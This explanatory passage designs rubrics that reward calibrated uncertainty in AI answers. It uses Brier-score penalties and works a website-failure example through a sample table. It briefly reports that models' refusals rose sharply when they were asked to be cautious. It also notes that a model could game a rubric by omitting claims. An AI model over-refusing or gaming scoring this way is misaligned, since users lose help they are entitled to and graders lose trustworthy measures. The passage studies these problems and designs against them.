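Raters may score cautious answers lower unless the rubric explicitly gives credit for caution. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it, and answers written in a cautious tone received the lowest ratings. Refusals may explain some of this penalty, since they rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% when the researchers asked models to be cautious.

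Developers can reward honest doubt with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If an answer gives a probability for a claim, the penalty is:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A claim stated as fact counts as a probability of 1. In the website failure example, the claim that Tuesday's update caused a shortage has a 0.3 chance of being true. The expected penalty is 0.70 if the claim is stated as fact and 0.21 if it is given a probability of 0.3.

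To keep a model from avoiding all penalties by saying nothing, the rubric can list the points an answer should address and treat a missing point as a probability of 50%, which always carries a penalty of 0.25. Admitting a 30% chance then scores slightly better than omitting the point, and false certainty scores much worse than either. Hedging everything at 50% scores no better than silence. The scoring works properly only if answers include numbers, because words such as "may" have no fixed probability. Developers must also eventually learn which claims were true.

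### A sample rubric

The following rubric combines several of these designs. Nobody has tested the combination, so a developer should try it on nested pairs first.

1. Open any evidence the answer cites, and note anything that does not exist or does not support the claim.
2. Imagine 100 failures with the same evidence. In how many would the main claim be true?
3. Take each further claim in turn. In how many of the remaining cases would it be true as well?
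4. How many claims does the answer state as fact without evidence?
5. If the whole answer were true, how fully would it explain the failure, from 0 to 4?
6. If the whole answer were true, how much would it help the engineer, from 0 to 4?

The table applies it to both explanations, neither of which cites any evidence. The counts come from the probabilities used throughout the example, and the scores for explanation and usefulness are ones a rater might give. The last row shows the expected total Brier penalty if a good answer should address the database, the update and the faulty service.

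| | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim true | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Main claim and update both true | not claimed | 30 of 100 |
| Everything true | 60 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Claims stated as fact without evidence | 1 | 3 |
| Explanation, if true | 1 | 3 |
| Usefulness, if true | 1 | 4 |
| Expected penalty (lower is better) | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The short answer scores higher than the detailed one on truth but lower on explanation and usefulness. A developer training a model to be accurate should use the rubric rows about truth, but an engineer who can check each claim in a minute may reasonably choose the detailed answer.

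The assistant could do better than both by giving the same details with honest probabilities: a 60% chance that the database ran out of connections, a 30% chance that Tuesday's update caused this, and an 18% chance that the fault also lay in the payment service. The engineer would still know where to look, the assistant would not present any claim as fact without evidence, and the expected penalty would fall to 0.60.
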